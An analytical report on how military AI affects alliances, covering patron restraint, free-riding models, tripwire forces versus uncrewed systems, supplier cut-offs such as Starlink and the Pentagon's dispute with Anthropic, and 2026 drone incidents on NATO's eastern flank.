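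Military AI could make it harder for a patron to restrain an ally. In 1956 Eisenhower forced Israel, Britain and France out of Sinai by threatening to cut aid and support UN sanctions. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees until Israel froze the building of settlements. Both presidents were pressing governments that could still change their minds. A patron cannot dissuade an automated battery that is about to fire under settings its crew entered last month, so it would have to press the ally when the ally chooses those settings. The patron would have one advantage at that stage, because it can ask to see the boundaries of an automatic-fire zone but cannot inspect a prime minister's intentions.

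A patron can stay out of an ally's war only if its own forces are not attacked, and that may depend more on the adversary's arrangements than on the ally's. Rubio said Iran had delegated its orders to field commanders, so an attack by anyone would bring a response against American forces (ABC News, 2026). "It was automatic," he said. If his account is right, Washington could not have stayed out by declining to join Israel, because American troops in the region would have come under fire anyway. Rubio was describing orders to people, not software, but an adversary that programmed such a response into its weapons would leave the patron even less choice.

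*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme scenario, in which leaders show toughness by coding red lines into fleets of drones, until one violation sets off another and leads to global war. The scenario assumes that nearly all military control has passed to AI, which is far from the systems that small and middle powers field today. For now, software can start a firefight, but governments still decide whether to send armies, and at that point the older restraints apply again.

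### When the war belongs to the patron

Peh and colleagues describe how weak allies hold a patron back by raising objections in private meetings, seeking support from other countries and talking to the adversary directly. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington to make the Chinese Nationalists give up the disputed islands. In the 1991 Gulf War, Japan sent money but refused to send troops to fight, and in 2011 Norway scaled back its part in NATO's Libya campaign while staying in the coalition.

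These methods take weeks, and they work best when an ally's contribution is easy to reduce. Norway could bring its jets home. An ally whose radars feed the patron's targeting network contributes to every strike that uses the data, even if its government opposes the war. It could disconnect the radars, but it might then lose the patron's warnings of incoming missiles.

The patron's drones create a moral hazard too. If the patron launches them from an ally's territory, it risks no pilots and its cities may be thousands of kilometres away, while the adversary's missiles can reach the host, as the Gulf states with American bases learned in 2026. The host can ask for a veto over launches from its soil, but vetoing them one by one is of little use if the patron's software launches within seconds, so the host would have to decide beforehand which missions to allow.

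## Does AI let small allies contribute less, or make them contribute more?

AI could make it easier for small allies to free-ride on their patron if the patron shares its software and warnings with every member of the alliance free of charge. But AI needs radar tracks and recordings from the places where an attack would come, and a small state on the border may be the only ally able to collect them.

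### Why the largest ally pays the most

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains free-riding without assuming that small states are lazy or dishonest. It treats defence against a common enemy as a public good, because nobody can easily stop an ally from benefiting and protecting one more ally costs the others little. Once NATO was defending Germany and France against the Soviet Union, for example, defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra. Each ally weighs the cost of its own spending against the benefit to itself and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

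Suppose each state values protection at *v* × ln(*G*), where *G* is the alliance's total spending, and its net benefit is that value minus its own spending. Another unit of spending is worth *v*/*G* to the state, so it keeps spending until *v*/*G* falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Alone, a large state with a *v* of 100 would spend 100, and a small state with a *v* of 10 would spend 10. In an alliance, the large state still spends 100, so another unit is worth only 10/100, or 0.1, to the small state, which therefore spends nothing.

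The alliance also spends too little on defence. Another unit is worth 110/*G* to the two states together, so the best total for them is 110. With ten small allies the best total would be 200, but the large state would still be the only one paying, and it would spend only 100.

In practice, small states do spend money on defence. One reason is that a large ally that has already spent a lot has less left for everything else, so it stops spending sooner than in this example. Another is that armed forces also serve purely national aims. In 1964 Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 NATO members that Olson and Zeckhauser compared, but it spent 7.7 per cent of its national product on defence while fighting an independence movement in Angola. Only the United States, at 9.0 per cent, spent a larger share.

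Across the 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which supports the theory. But a few countries strongly affect this result. Leaving out Portugal raises the correlation to 0.73, while leaving out only the largest and smallest members, the United States and Luxembourg, cuts it to 0.19.

Olson and Zeckhauser also expected free-riding to fade in a major war or under extreme insecurity. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew. Insecurity may also explain why Estonia, one of NATO's smallest members, has committed 5 per cent of its GDP to defence.

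### When only the small ally can supply part of the defence

Now suppose that protection needs both the large ally's missiles, aircraft and satellites (*L*), with a weight of 0.7, and the small ally's border sensors and data (*S*), with a weight of 0.3. Neither ally can supply the other's part. Each state values protection at *v* × (0.7 ln *L* + 0.3 ln *S*), where *v* is 100 for the large ally and 10 for the small one, so if either part is missing, the other is useless. Each ally spends until one more unit of spending adds only one unit of value. The large ally reaches that point when 70/*L* equals 1 and the small one when 3/*S* equals 1, so they spend 70 and 3.

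The small ally now contributes something, but it pays about 4 per cent of the cost and receives about 9 per cent of the benefit. The border has only 3 units of sensors, while 33 would be best for the two states together. One more unit would be worth 10 to the large ally, so it has good reason to help pay for more, and the result depends on how it does so.

| Arrangement | Large ally spends | Small ally spends | Border sensors |
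|---|---|---|---|
| Either ally can supply all of the defence | 100 | 0 | Not separate |
| Only the small ally can supply sensors | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| The large ally may buy sensors for the border too | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| The allies split the cost of every sensor 10 to 1 | 100 | 3 | 33 |

If the large ally can buy the sensors itself, the small one stops paying and free-rides again. Splitting the cost of each sensor in proportion to each ally's benefit avoids this, and the alliance gets 33 sensors instead of 3 while the small ally still pays only the price of 3. But the small ally would rather have 30 sensors for free than 33 for the price of 3, so it has a reason to wait and see whether the large ally will pay for everything.

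Olson and Zeckhauser found some evidence that cost-sharing works. NATO members paid for common pipelines and supply depots according to agreed percentages, and smaller members paid a larger share of their income toward these projects than big ones did (a correlation of −0.54). But the sites were in continental Europe and eventually became the host countries' property, so the hosts also had a private reason to pay.

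These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the small ally's part had a weight of 0.5, it would spend 5 and the large ally 50. Whether AI makes small allies contribute more therefore depends on how much of an AI-enabled defence only they can supply.

### Shared software and local data

Some parts of military AI are close to public goods, while others protect only the place where they stand.

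| Part of the system | Can allies share it without using it up? | Who can supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes, since copying costs almost nothing | Any ally with enough data, computing power and engineers |
| Warning of an attack | Yes | Any ally whose sensors can see the attacker |
| Recordings of local aircraft, weather and terrain | Yes | Mainly the border state |
| Sites for ground sensors | Only in part, since each site covers one area | Only the border state |
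| Interceptors | No, since each can be fired only once | Any ally that buys or builds them |

The owner of an AI model can refuse to share it, so the model is not a pure public good. *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975), which refined the original theory, makes the same point about some other defence spending that states can divide up or withhold. But a patron that has already trained a model for itself can let a small ally use it at little extra cost, which gives the ally less reason to train its own.

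A border state can offer its allies a location for radars. The Earth's curvature hides low-flying drones, so a radar on a 10-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 100 metres only within about 54 kilometres, even over flat ground. No ground radar in Germany can detect such drones at Estonia's border, but an ally can fly a radar aircraft there or pay for radars on Estonian soil. Allies can easily replace the equipment but not the site, so most real cases probably fall between the second and third rows of the spending table.

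A small state's recordings lose some of their bargaining value once it shares them, because the patron can train a model on them and give copies of the model to everyone. The small state may therefore withhold its recordings until it gets something in return, such as access to the finished model.

### Allies with AI and allies without it

Some allies may contribute little because they cannot do more. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* divides allies into AI "haves", with the engineers, money and procurement offices to adopt the technology, and "have-nots", many of which are still replacing Cold War equipment. Public opposition can also hold back a rich state. In a survey Lin-Greenberg cites, 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans.

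In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, many members had few precision-guided bombs and little training in using them, so a small number of allies had to carry out the campaign. If AI becomes as necessary as those bombs were, allies without it will leave more of the work to others even if their governments want to help. The patron would then carry the same extra burden as if those allies were free-riding on purpose.

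Two allies that both have AI may still struggle to combine their systems. Training a classifier takes large amounts of raw data, but allies usually give one another finished intelligence reports, which leave out technical details. Raw data can reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot see. Governments also worry about what an ally will do with the information. Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against the Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. Even within the US armed forces, drone video sits on separate networks in different formats.

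Lin-Greenberg suggests a technique called secure multiparty computation, which lets several states run a calculation on their combined data without showing one another the inputs. An alliance centre could then report a likely target without revealing which radar had found it. NATO has also joined up incompatible networks before. In Afghanistan, it combined a shared computer system with new intelligence agreements so that forces from more than three dozen countries could exchange battlefield information.

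Allies would still have to agree on what the software may do. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) reports that the United States uses AI in targeting, while most European allies are more cautious, and that they have no common standard for its use there. A European state might therefore supply warning data but refuse to let an ally use them to choose targets. The paper proposes starting with less contentious uses, such as logistics and cyber defence.

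### The EU drone wall

The European Union's "drone wall" is a planned network of anti-drone sensors and weapons along the EU's eastern border. *Unity or Fragmentation?* (Vllasi and Scheidegger, 2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, credits the Baltic states with starting it. Estonia and Latvia had recorded drone incursions and did not want to wait for an EU programme. The European Commission later adopted the idea, aiming for a first capability in late 2026 and a complete network by the end of 2027.

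Vllasi and Scheidegger argue that when the EU launched the project, Estonia and Latvia already had a working capability and were asking for money to expand it. Their main evidence is a memorandum that the Estonian company DefSecIntel and the Latvian company Origin Robotics signed in September 2025, the month of the launch. The memorandum is an agreement to work together, so it shows that Baltic industry moved early but not that a network was operating.

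Small frontline states are pushing for the drone wall as a common defence, while countries farther from Russia object to its cost and question its feasibility. This reverses the usual complaint that small allies contribute too little. Some larger members also want to keep control of what they buy, which could leave incompatible systems along different parts of the border. Distant states can expect the Baltic states to build much of the wall anyway, since its sensors and short-range interceptors protect the Baltic states first. The distant states would still benefit from its warnings and from every drone it stopped on the way west.

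In June 2026 the frontline states asked for a common anti-drone system with EU funding, according to Libertad Digital's *Los países del flanco Este de la UE piden activar la iniciativa* (2026). Reuters' *EU Commission proposes five major cross-border defence projects* (2026) reported in July that 26 of the EU's 27 members had joined a general drone and counter-drone project, but only 13 had joined Eastern Flank Watch, which is devoted to the eastern border. Norway and Ukraine joined both.

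EU governments approved the projects in September. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) reports €325 million in funding from the EU's defence industry programme, while planned budgets run up to €80 billion per project. The €325 million would cover less than half a per cent of the largest budget. More EU money may follow, but current funding is far from the 10-to-1 split in the example above.

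Progress may also be slow. Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026) describes a confidential EU report, which found that investment in counter-drone systems grew sixfold in 2025 but that only a third of the programmes would deliver by 2030. It attributed this to fragmented buying and industry's struggle to keep up with drone technology. Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, expects NATO's parallel programme on its eastern flank to have a first counter-drone capability in 2027.

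It is also unclear how much of the wall will depend on AI, since radars, jammers and many interceptors work without it. The frontline states' recordings would matter most for the software that classifies targets.

### Specialisation or free-riding?

A small state that concentrates on sensors or software may be spending its money well. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, argued that allies should each supply what they produce relatively cheaply, much as countries do in trade. They suggested that in NATO the United States might provide the missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry. They accepted that governments may prefer self-sufficiency. A state with excellent sensors but no interceptors depends heavily on an ally coming to its aid.

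Specialisation becomes free-riding when a state uses it as an excuse to spend less. Suppose a small state disbands a battalion that costs €100 million a year and spends €30 million on border sensors. Its allies gain the sensors, but they must replace the battalion and put their own soldiers at risk. If the state instead spends the full €100 million on sensors and interceptors, it changes its contribution without cutting its budget. Its allies are then better off if they needed the sensors and interceptors more than the battalion.

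Budget shares can't settle whether AI makes small allies contribute more or less. *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities* (Hildebrandt, 1990), a RAND study, proposed measuring a state's burden as the part of its contribution that benefits its allies, divided by its national income plus the benefit it receives from them. Take two states that each have an income of 1,000 and receive protection worth 200. One spends 50, of which 10 benefits its allies, so its burden is 10/1,200, or 0.8 per cent. The other spends 30, of which 20 benefits its allies, so its burden is 1.7 per cent. The second state spends less but contributes twice as much to the alliance. It is hard, however, to estimate how much of the output of a radar, for example, benefits allies.

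At The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies promised to raise defence and security spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for core defence and the rest for related needs such as infrastructure. This makes it harder for a government to present a cheap niche capability as its whole contribution. But because the target measures spending, a state can meet it without buying anything its allies need.

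So far, niches seem to have added to conventional forces more than replaced them. Estonia's largest announced purchase was ammunition rather than software. A small state can also gain influence from its specialty, which gives it a reason of its own to contribute. Estonia's cyber expertise, for example, gave it a leading part in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine. Some of the most useful niches have nothing to do with AI. By May 2026 a Czech-led scheme had supplied Ukraine with more than a million artillery shells, according to Vllasi and Scheidegger. They also find that Europe still depends heavily on the United States for transport aircraft, long-range strike and intelligence from space, so the United States still supplies the most expensive capabilities.

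EU members increased their defence budgets by 79 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU’s ability to respond to a foreign invasion by 2030*, which reports on a review by the EU's auditors. This seems inconsistent with the idea that AI is already letting allies do less, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American pressure could have hidden such an effect. Defence budgets also rarely list AI separately, because it is often part of a radar or drone purchase. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, which would require comparing allies that face a similar threat and similar pressure from Washington but adopted AI at different times, and tracking which other forces each cut or kept.

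## Does AI make a small ally easier to abandon?

An ally that supplies sensors and data still needs its patron to defend it in a war. AI could weaken the patron's promise to do so in two ways. If drones and sensors replace the patron's soldiers, an attack may not kill any of the patron's people. And if the ally's defences run on the patron's data, software and satellite links, the patron can withhold its help without moving any troops.

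### Why allies want foreign soldiers on their soil

A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack but sits where an attack would hit it. In 1966 the American economist Thomas Schelling explained its purpose using West Berlin, where 7,000 American soldiers could not have held off the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and their deaths would leave the United States unable to back out gracefully. A government can more easily find excuses not to honor a treaty, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938.

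Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that the deaths of tripwire troops firmly commit a government to fight. In the autumn of 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, and President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually brought its troops home. An attacker may also hope to overrun the tripwire, seize the territory it wants and dig in before reinforcements arrive, leaving its enemy to choose between a difficult counter-attack and accepting the loss. Berlin is weak evidence that tripwires deter, because archives opened since 1966 indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade the city.

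Reiter and Poast conclude that troops deter when there are enough of them to change the local balance of power. They argue that a large American force kept North Korea from attacking in 1949, and that the small force that remained in 1950 did not. The comparison fits their theory, but other things changed between 1949 and 1950, including Stalin's willingness to approve an invasion.

Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on their troops overseas. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the results fit a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. Surveys cannot show what a president would do. Reiter and Poast cite research in which leaders' speeches could stir up the public's desire for revenge or leave it dormant.

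*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, takes the opposing view that even a small force constrains the government that sent it, because nationalism exists in every country. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) offers some support from American alliances since the Second World War. Deterrence held better when a larger share of American military power was on the ally's own territory, and failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside it. This result concerns where the forces are, so it does not show whether a drone on an ally's airfield deters as much as a soldier.

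### What a host loses when machines replace soldiers

*NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes NATO's plan for a strip along its eastern border where only uncrewed systems would operate at the start of a war. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command told Ruitenberg that the idea was "all about machines taking the risk".

Stijnman (2026) warns in *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* that an attacker might then expect to take a small piece of territory without killing any allied soldiers. Narva, an Estonian city on the Russian border, could lie in a strip without allied soldiers. If NATO's nearest soldiers were 30 kilometres back, Russia could occupy the city and stop, and the allies would have to decide whether to be the first to kill.

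Stijnman, a Dutch army officer, does not want to go back to the old garrisons because their barracks are in known places and their radios are easy to detect, which makes them a tempting first target. He recommends dispersed uncrewed systems together with a small but visible allied force.

So far, NATO has planned the strip as an addition to its troops, and it also intends to expand its Baltic battlegroups from 1,000–1,500 soldiers each to brigades of 3,000–5,000. American soldiers left the Baltic states in 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI. *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* (Apps, 2026) reports that fewer than 100 remained in Estonia by July, barely a sixth of the number there the previous winter. Officials attributed the drop to Washington's cancellation of a 5,000-strong deployment to Poland. Apps suggests that Washington may have wanted fewer Americans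 at risk if Russia attacked. AI could make such a withdrawal easier to justify, because a patron could point to the sensors it was leaving behind.

If a patron replaces the troops it stations in an ally with drones, the ally loses whatever chance there was that those troops' deaths would bring the patron into a war. Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that losing a drone would not have the same effect. But drones also let the patron help with less risk to its own troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020) note that existing research finds more public support for fighting when weapons spare a country's own troops, though they think the effect may be overstated.

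*Rethinking Reassurance* (Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg, 2018) argues that armed drones and ship-based air defences can reassure nervous allies better than a token force. A patron that risks few lives has less reason to pull out when war approaches, and the weapons can do real damage to an attacker. Former Baltic officials told the researchers that both soldiers and advanced weapons increased their confidence. One, from Estonia's defence ministry, said that having such weapons "improves the effectiveness of tripwire forces", which supports using both. But Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg consider a permanent base the best signal. A patron can also withdraw drones and ships within a day.

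Suppose that an attacker values seizing a border town at 10 and a war with the patron at −40. Its expected result from attacking is 10 × *s* − 40 × *p*, where *s* is the chance that the seizure succeeds and *p* is the chance that the patron fights. The attacker holds back if the result is negative.

| Force at the border | *s* | *p* | Attacker's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token troops, if deaths strongly affect the patron | 100% | 30% | −2 |
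| Token troops, if deaths barely affect the patron | 100% | 22% | +1.2 |
| Machines that never stop an attack | 100% | 20% | +2 |
| Machines that stop three attacks in ten | 70% | 20% | −1 |
| The same machines and token troops, if deaths barely affect the patron | 70% | 22% | −1.8 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the dispute about tripwires. If soldiers' deaths make the patron much more likely to intervene, machines must stop more than one attack in five to make up for the soldiers' absence. If Reiter and Poast are right, the token force was not deterring anyone, so the host loses little by replacing it with machines that work. But an enemy can jam or deceive the machines, and the host may not learn how well they work until it is attacked.

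RAND found that allies may not mind the switch to uncrewed systems and that crewed ones may deter better. Both can be true if the ally cares whether its patron will stay and the attacker cares what would happen if it pushed past the patron's forces. If so, a small state would feel as safe as before while its neighbour grew bolder. But no player in RAND's game stood to lose a real garrison, so real governments might react differently.

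### What stops working when a supplier withdraws

A patron can also keep its troops in place but cut off the services its ally's weapons depend on. Some cuts take effect at once, while others take years.

| What the patron or a company supplies | What the ally loses without it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet | Control of distant drones and the video they send back | At once |
| Intelligence | Early warning of launches and fresh targets for long-range weapons | At once |
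| A model or cloud service that the supplier runs | Software that labels, ranks or summarises; staff do the work by hand | At once |
| Satellite images | A way to check what is moving behind the border | Within days |
| Software updates | The ability to recognise new threats; the system still runs | Over months |
| Chips | Replacements and growth; installed chips still run | Over years |

Only the model is AI, but AI-enabled systems tend to need several of the others as well.

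The best-known cut-off involved Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards Russian warships off occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. After Musk replied that SpaceX had deactivated nothing, Isaacson corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage, and that Musk refused when they asked him to enable it. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, said in its own correction that Musk "had already disabled" the coverage before the attack began, according to The Daily Wire's *Author Corrects Reporting On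 Elon Musk Cutting Ukraine's Access To Starlink*. The accounts differ on whether SpaceX ever switched off coverage near Crimea, but they agree that Ukraine asked for it and Musk refused.

Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). His reasoning matches the fear of entrapment in Snyder's theory, although SpaceX is a company and Ukraine was its customer, not a treaty ally. Ukraine saw the refusal as abandonment, and Mykhailo Podolyak, a presidential adviser, replied that civilians and children were dying as a result (Snopes, 2023). Musk may have overestimated the danger, since Ukraine later sank or damaged many of the fleet's ships by other means and Russia did not extend the war to NATO in response.

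Musk also ordered engineers to cut coverage over part of Ukraine's Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive that September, three people familiar with the order told Reuters, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Brovko, summarising the same investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, writes that at least a hundred terminals went offline, disrupting drones, artillery and a plan to encircle Russian troops. If the sources are right, this was more serious than the refusal over Crimea, because Ukrainian soldiers were already relying on the service.

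Neither case involved AI, since people steered the drones. Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that operators use the link to guide sea drones and to classify targets from their video. A drone that could navigate and recognise a warship by itself would not have needed the link for the last part of its journey. Onboard AI can therefore make an ally harder to cut off, but it also removes the person who checks the target.

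Governments can do the same with intelligence. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US government provided. The military effect is hard to isolate, because Russian troops were retaking ground in Russia's Kursk region during the pause but had been advancing there before it. The political effect is clearer, since Washington resumed sharing when Ukraine made a concession by accepting an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

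A patron can also restrict what private companies sell to everyone. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that during the 2026 Iran war, the American firm Planet Labs withheld its images of Iran and the surrounding area at the White House's request, releasing them only case by case.

### Losing a model in somebody else's quarrel

NATO bought its version of Palantir's Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The American version depended on Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors, and gave itself six months to remove Claude. It reached a deal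 with Anthropic's rival OpenAI the same day. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, by Hiebert, cites press reports that American forces still used Claude in Maven hours later to assess intelligence and plan strikes on Iran.

Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in California, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while a parallel case continued. By June the company and the White House were talking again. Gupta argues that Anthropic could at least go to an American court, which a foreign military customer could not count on.

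The case also extends Snyder's idea of abandonment, because an ally could lose part of its command software in a dispute between its patron and a company, even if nobody meant to abandon it. If NATO's Maven relies on a single company's model in the same way, allied headquarters could have to replace that model on a timetable set in Washington. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, but staff must still test the new model, learn where it makes mistakes and rewrite the instructions they had tuned to the old one. The Pentagon allowed six months for the change, and a small ally would have fewer people to do it.

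Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a service down, makes it less accurate or substitutes an older version, and can deny having done so. Her example is a 200-millisecond delay in targeting, during which a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour travels 50 metres. The delay would matter for an interceptor in its last second of flight, but a crew with two minutes to decide would not notice it.

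Lower accuracy is a bigger danger. If a classifier's chance of spotting a hostile aircraft falls from 99 to 95 per cent, it will miss about 40 drones in a raid of 800 instead of 8. In a quiet period with only ten hostile objects a month, it would miss about one more every two and a half months, so an ally might not notice the change before a war. The ally could protect itself by regularly testing the software on its own recordings. In a test on 1,000 recordings of hostile aircraft, misses would rise from about 10 to 50. Gupta cites no case in which a government has degraded an ally's software this way.

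### What a sovereign system costs

A state can reduce these risks by controlling its own data, models and computers, often called sovereign AI. Few states control all of it. South Korea has committed $75 billion, but its national model project runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, and India does 90 per cent of its AI computing on American servers, according to Gupta. She treats both as forms of dependence, but in a crisis, chips already installed in Korean data centres would keep running if Washington stopped the next shipment, whereas an American provider could cut off access to its servers immediately. A government can get much of the protection of sovereign AI by keeping a working copy of each model on its own machines, even if it trained none of them.

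A small state that moves everything home may also put its data centres within range of an attacker. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war.

National systems also tend to work less well with allies' forces. NATO wants its members' AI to work together, but Ariga (2026) argues in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* that matching American platforms ties allies to American updates and testing rules. Ariga compares this to the F-35 fighter, whose European operators worry that Washington could ground their jets by withholding software updates. Such dependence limits buyers even without a quarrel. Gupta reports that India needs French approval to fit its own weapons to its French-made Rafale jets because France kept the source code.

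Whether a national system is worth its price depends on how likely the patron is to withdraw support. Suppose a shared system stops 90 per cent of attacking drones with the patron's support and 20 per cent without it, while a national system always stops 70 per cent. The national system stops more on average only if the chance of withdrawal is above about 29 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the shared system stops 83 per cent on average, or 88 per cent with the national system in reserve, but a small state may not be able to afford both.

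A more independent ally is also harder for its patron to restrain. SpaceX could stop an attack on the Russian fleet because Ukraine had no satellite network of its own. An ally with its own satellites, targeting software and long-range drones could carry out an attack that its patron opposed, and the patron might be drawn into the war that followed. A patron that foresees this may say in advance that it will not help, or attach more conditions to its promise of help. By Snyder's logic, the ally would then have protected itself against a cut-off but made its patron less likely to fight for it.

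### Does dependence tie the patron too?

Ariga points out that the United States also relies on its allies for critical minerals, chip production and data, and thinks this gives middle powers influence over how the shared systems work. The Netherlands dominates the market for advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan and South Korea have important roles in processing and design. But an ally that stops exporting such equipment hurts the United States over months or years, while the United States can cut an intelligence feed in minutes. In a short war, the ally could lose before its own leverage had any effect. Estonia has no comparable export, although its radar sites and recordings are useful to other allies.

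Bases give some allies faster leverage. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reports that the United States was likely to withdraw about 5,000 of its roughly 80,000 troops from Europe, rather than the 25,000 allies had feared. People familiar with the review attributed the change to higher European defence spending and to the Pentagon's realisation of how much it relied on forces in Europe to project power in the Middle East during the Iran war. The final decision was Trump's. Most of the cuts would be in Germany, while forces on the eastern flank would grow, and states on Russia's border were offering to pay part of the cost.

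Congress has also made it harder to withdraw troops. A 2025 law bars the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe, giving up bases or removing major equipment unless it first consults allies and analyses the risks. A cut of 5,000 from 80,000 would go slightly below that floor. The restrictions that The Straits Times lists do not cover intelligence feeds, satellite links or software, so an ally that accepts these in place of American troops may give up the better-protected form of support.

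## What has happened on NATO's eastern flank?

NATO's border with Russia and Belarus is the closest thing to a real test of these fears. Drones have repeatedly flown into allied airspace since September 2025, and NATO jets have shot down some and missed others. None of the incidents has led to a wider war, and in the cases below people decided whether to fire.

### From Russian drones to Ukrainian ones

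The first serious incident came in September 2025, when a group of plainly Russian drones crossed into Poland and two Dutch F-35s shot down several of them. Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, identifies them as Gerans, Russia's version of the Shahed, or Gerberas, a cheap decoy. Later that month Russian MiG fighters entered Estonian airspace, and nobody fired at them. When NATO's military committee met in Riga soon afterwards, officials said that members now knew how to respond to an intruder, with options from tracking it to shooting it down. According to Defense One's *NATO members say they’re confident, mostly coordinated* (2025), members had yet to settle some questions about authority and rules of engagement.

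In 2026 many of the drones that entered NATO airspace were Ukrainian. Ukraine had stepped up its long-range strikes on Russia, including its Baltic Sea ports. Russia defended itself partly by jamming satellite navigation and spoofing it with false signals, and some of the drones then strayed into Finland or the Baltic states.

The worst of these accidents happened in Latvia in May, when two stray Ukrainian drones hit a fuel depot. The accident helped to bring down the government. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa sacked the defence minister for failing to protect the country, then resigned just before a vote of no confidence, according to the Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution*.

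| Date | Country | What happened | Origin of the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Poland | Dutch F-35s shot down several drones | Russian |
| May 2026 | Latvia | Two drones hit a fuel depot | Ukrainian |
| 19 May 2026 | Estonia | A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone | Ukrainian |
| 8 June 2026 | Latvia | A French Rafale shot down a drone | Ukrainian |
| August 2026 | Latvia | A NATO jet shot down a drone | Ukrainian |
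| 15 September 2026 | Lithuania | Italian jets shot down a drone | Probably Russian |
| 11 November 2026 | Lithuania | Jets tried twice to shoot down a drone and failed | Unconfirmed |
| 27 November 2026 | Latvia | Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned | Unidentified |

NATO jets had patrolled the Baltic skies since 2004 without firing a shot. Between 19 May and 15 September 2026 they shot down four drones, three of them Ukrainian strays, according to the list in The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026). A rule that treated every intruder as Russian would have misidentified those three.

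The fourth was the first drone shot down over Lithuania. ABC News' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026) confirms that Italian jets destroyed it near the village of Pratkūnai. Lithuanian officials said at first that they did not know where it came from, although it had probably entered from Belarus. Five days later, Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) still called it only "probably Russian", even though investigators had the wreckage.

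### The night of 10–11 November

On the night of 10–11 November 2026, Ukraine attacked north-western Russia and set fire to the port area of Ust-Luga. Lithuanian officials tracked three drones over Belarus. None entered Lithuania, but one flew into Latvia and on towards northern Russia. At about 1.20 a.m. they detected a fourth. It crossed from Belarus into southern Lithuania, seems to have passed briefly through Poland, and turned north through Lithuania towards Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.

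NATO jets identified the drone by sight near Kaunas but did not fire, because the debris would have fallen on a built-up area. Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas, Lithuania's chief of defence staff, gave this account in *Kariuomenė* (2026), a report by the Baltic news agency BNS. After the drone left the city, conditions worsened and the jets had to make several approaches. They tried twice to shoot it down, but both attempts failed. One missile missed and self-destructed, and its remains landed in the Biržai district, near the Latvian border. The drone continued into Latvia, where the trackers lost it.

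The defenders had enough time to respond. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), Lithuania lifted the nationwide alert at about 2.30 a.m., about 70 minutes after the first detection. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 210 kilometres in that time, or most of the length of the country. Faster software would have made little difference because people had many minutes to decide. The jets needed a better way to hit a small, slow target in the dark.

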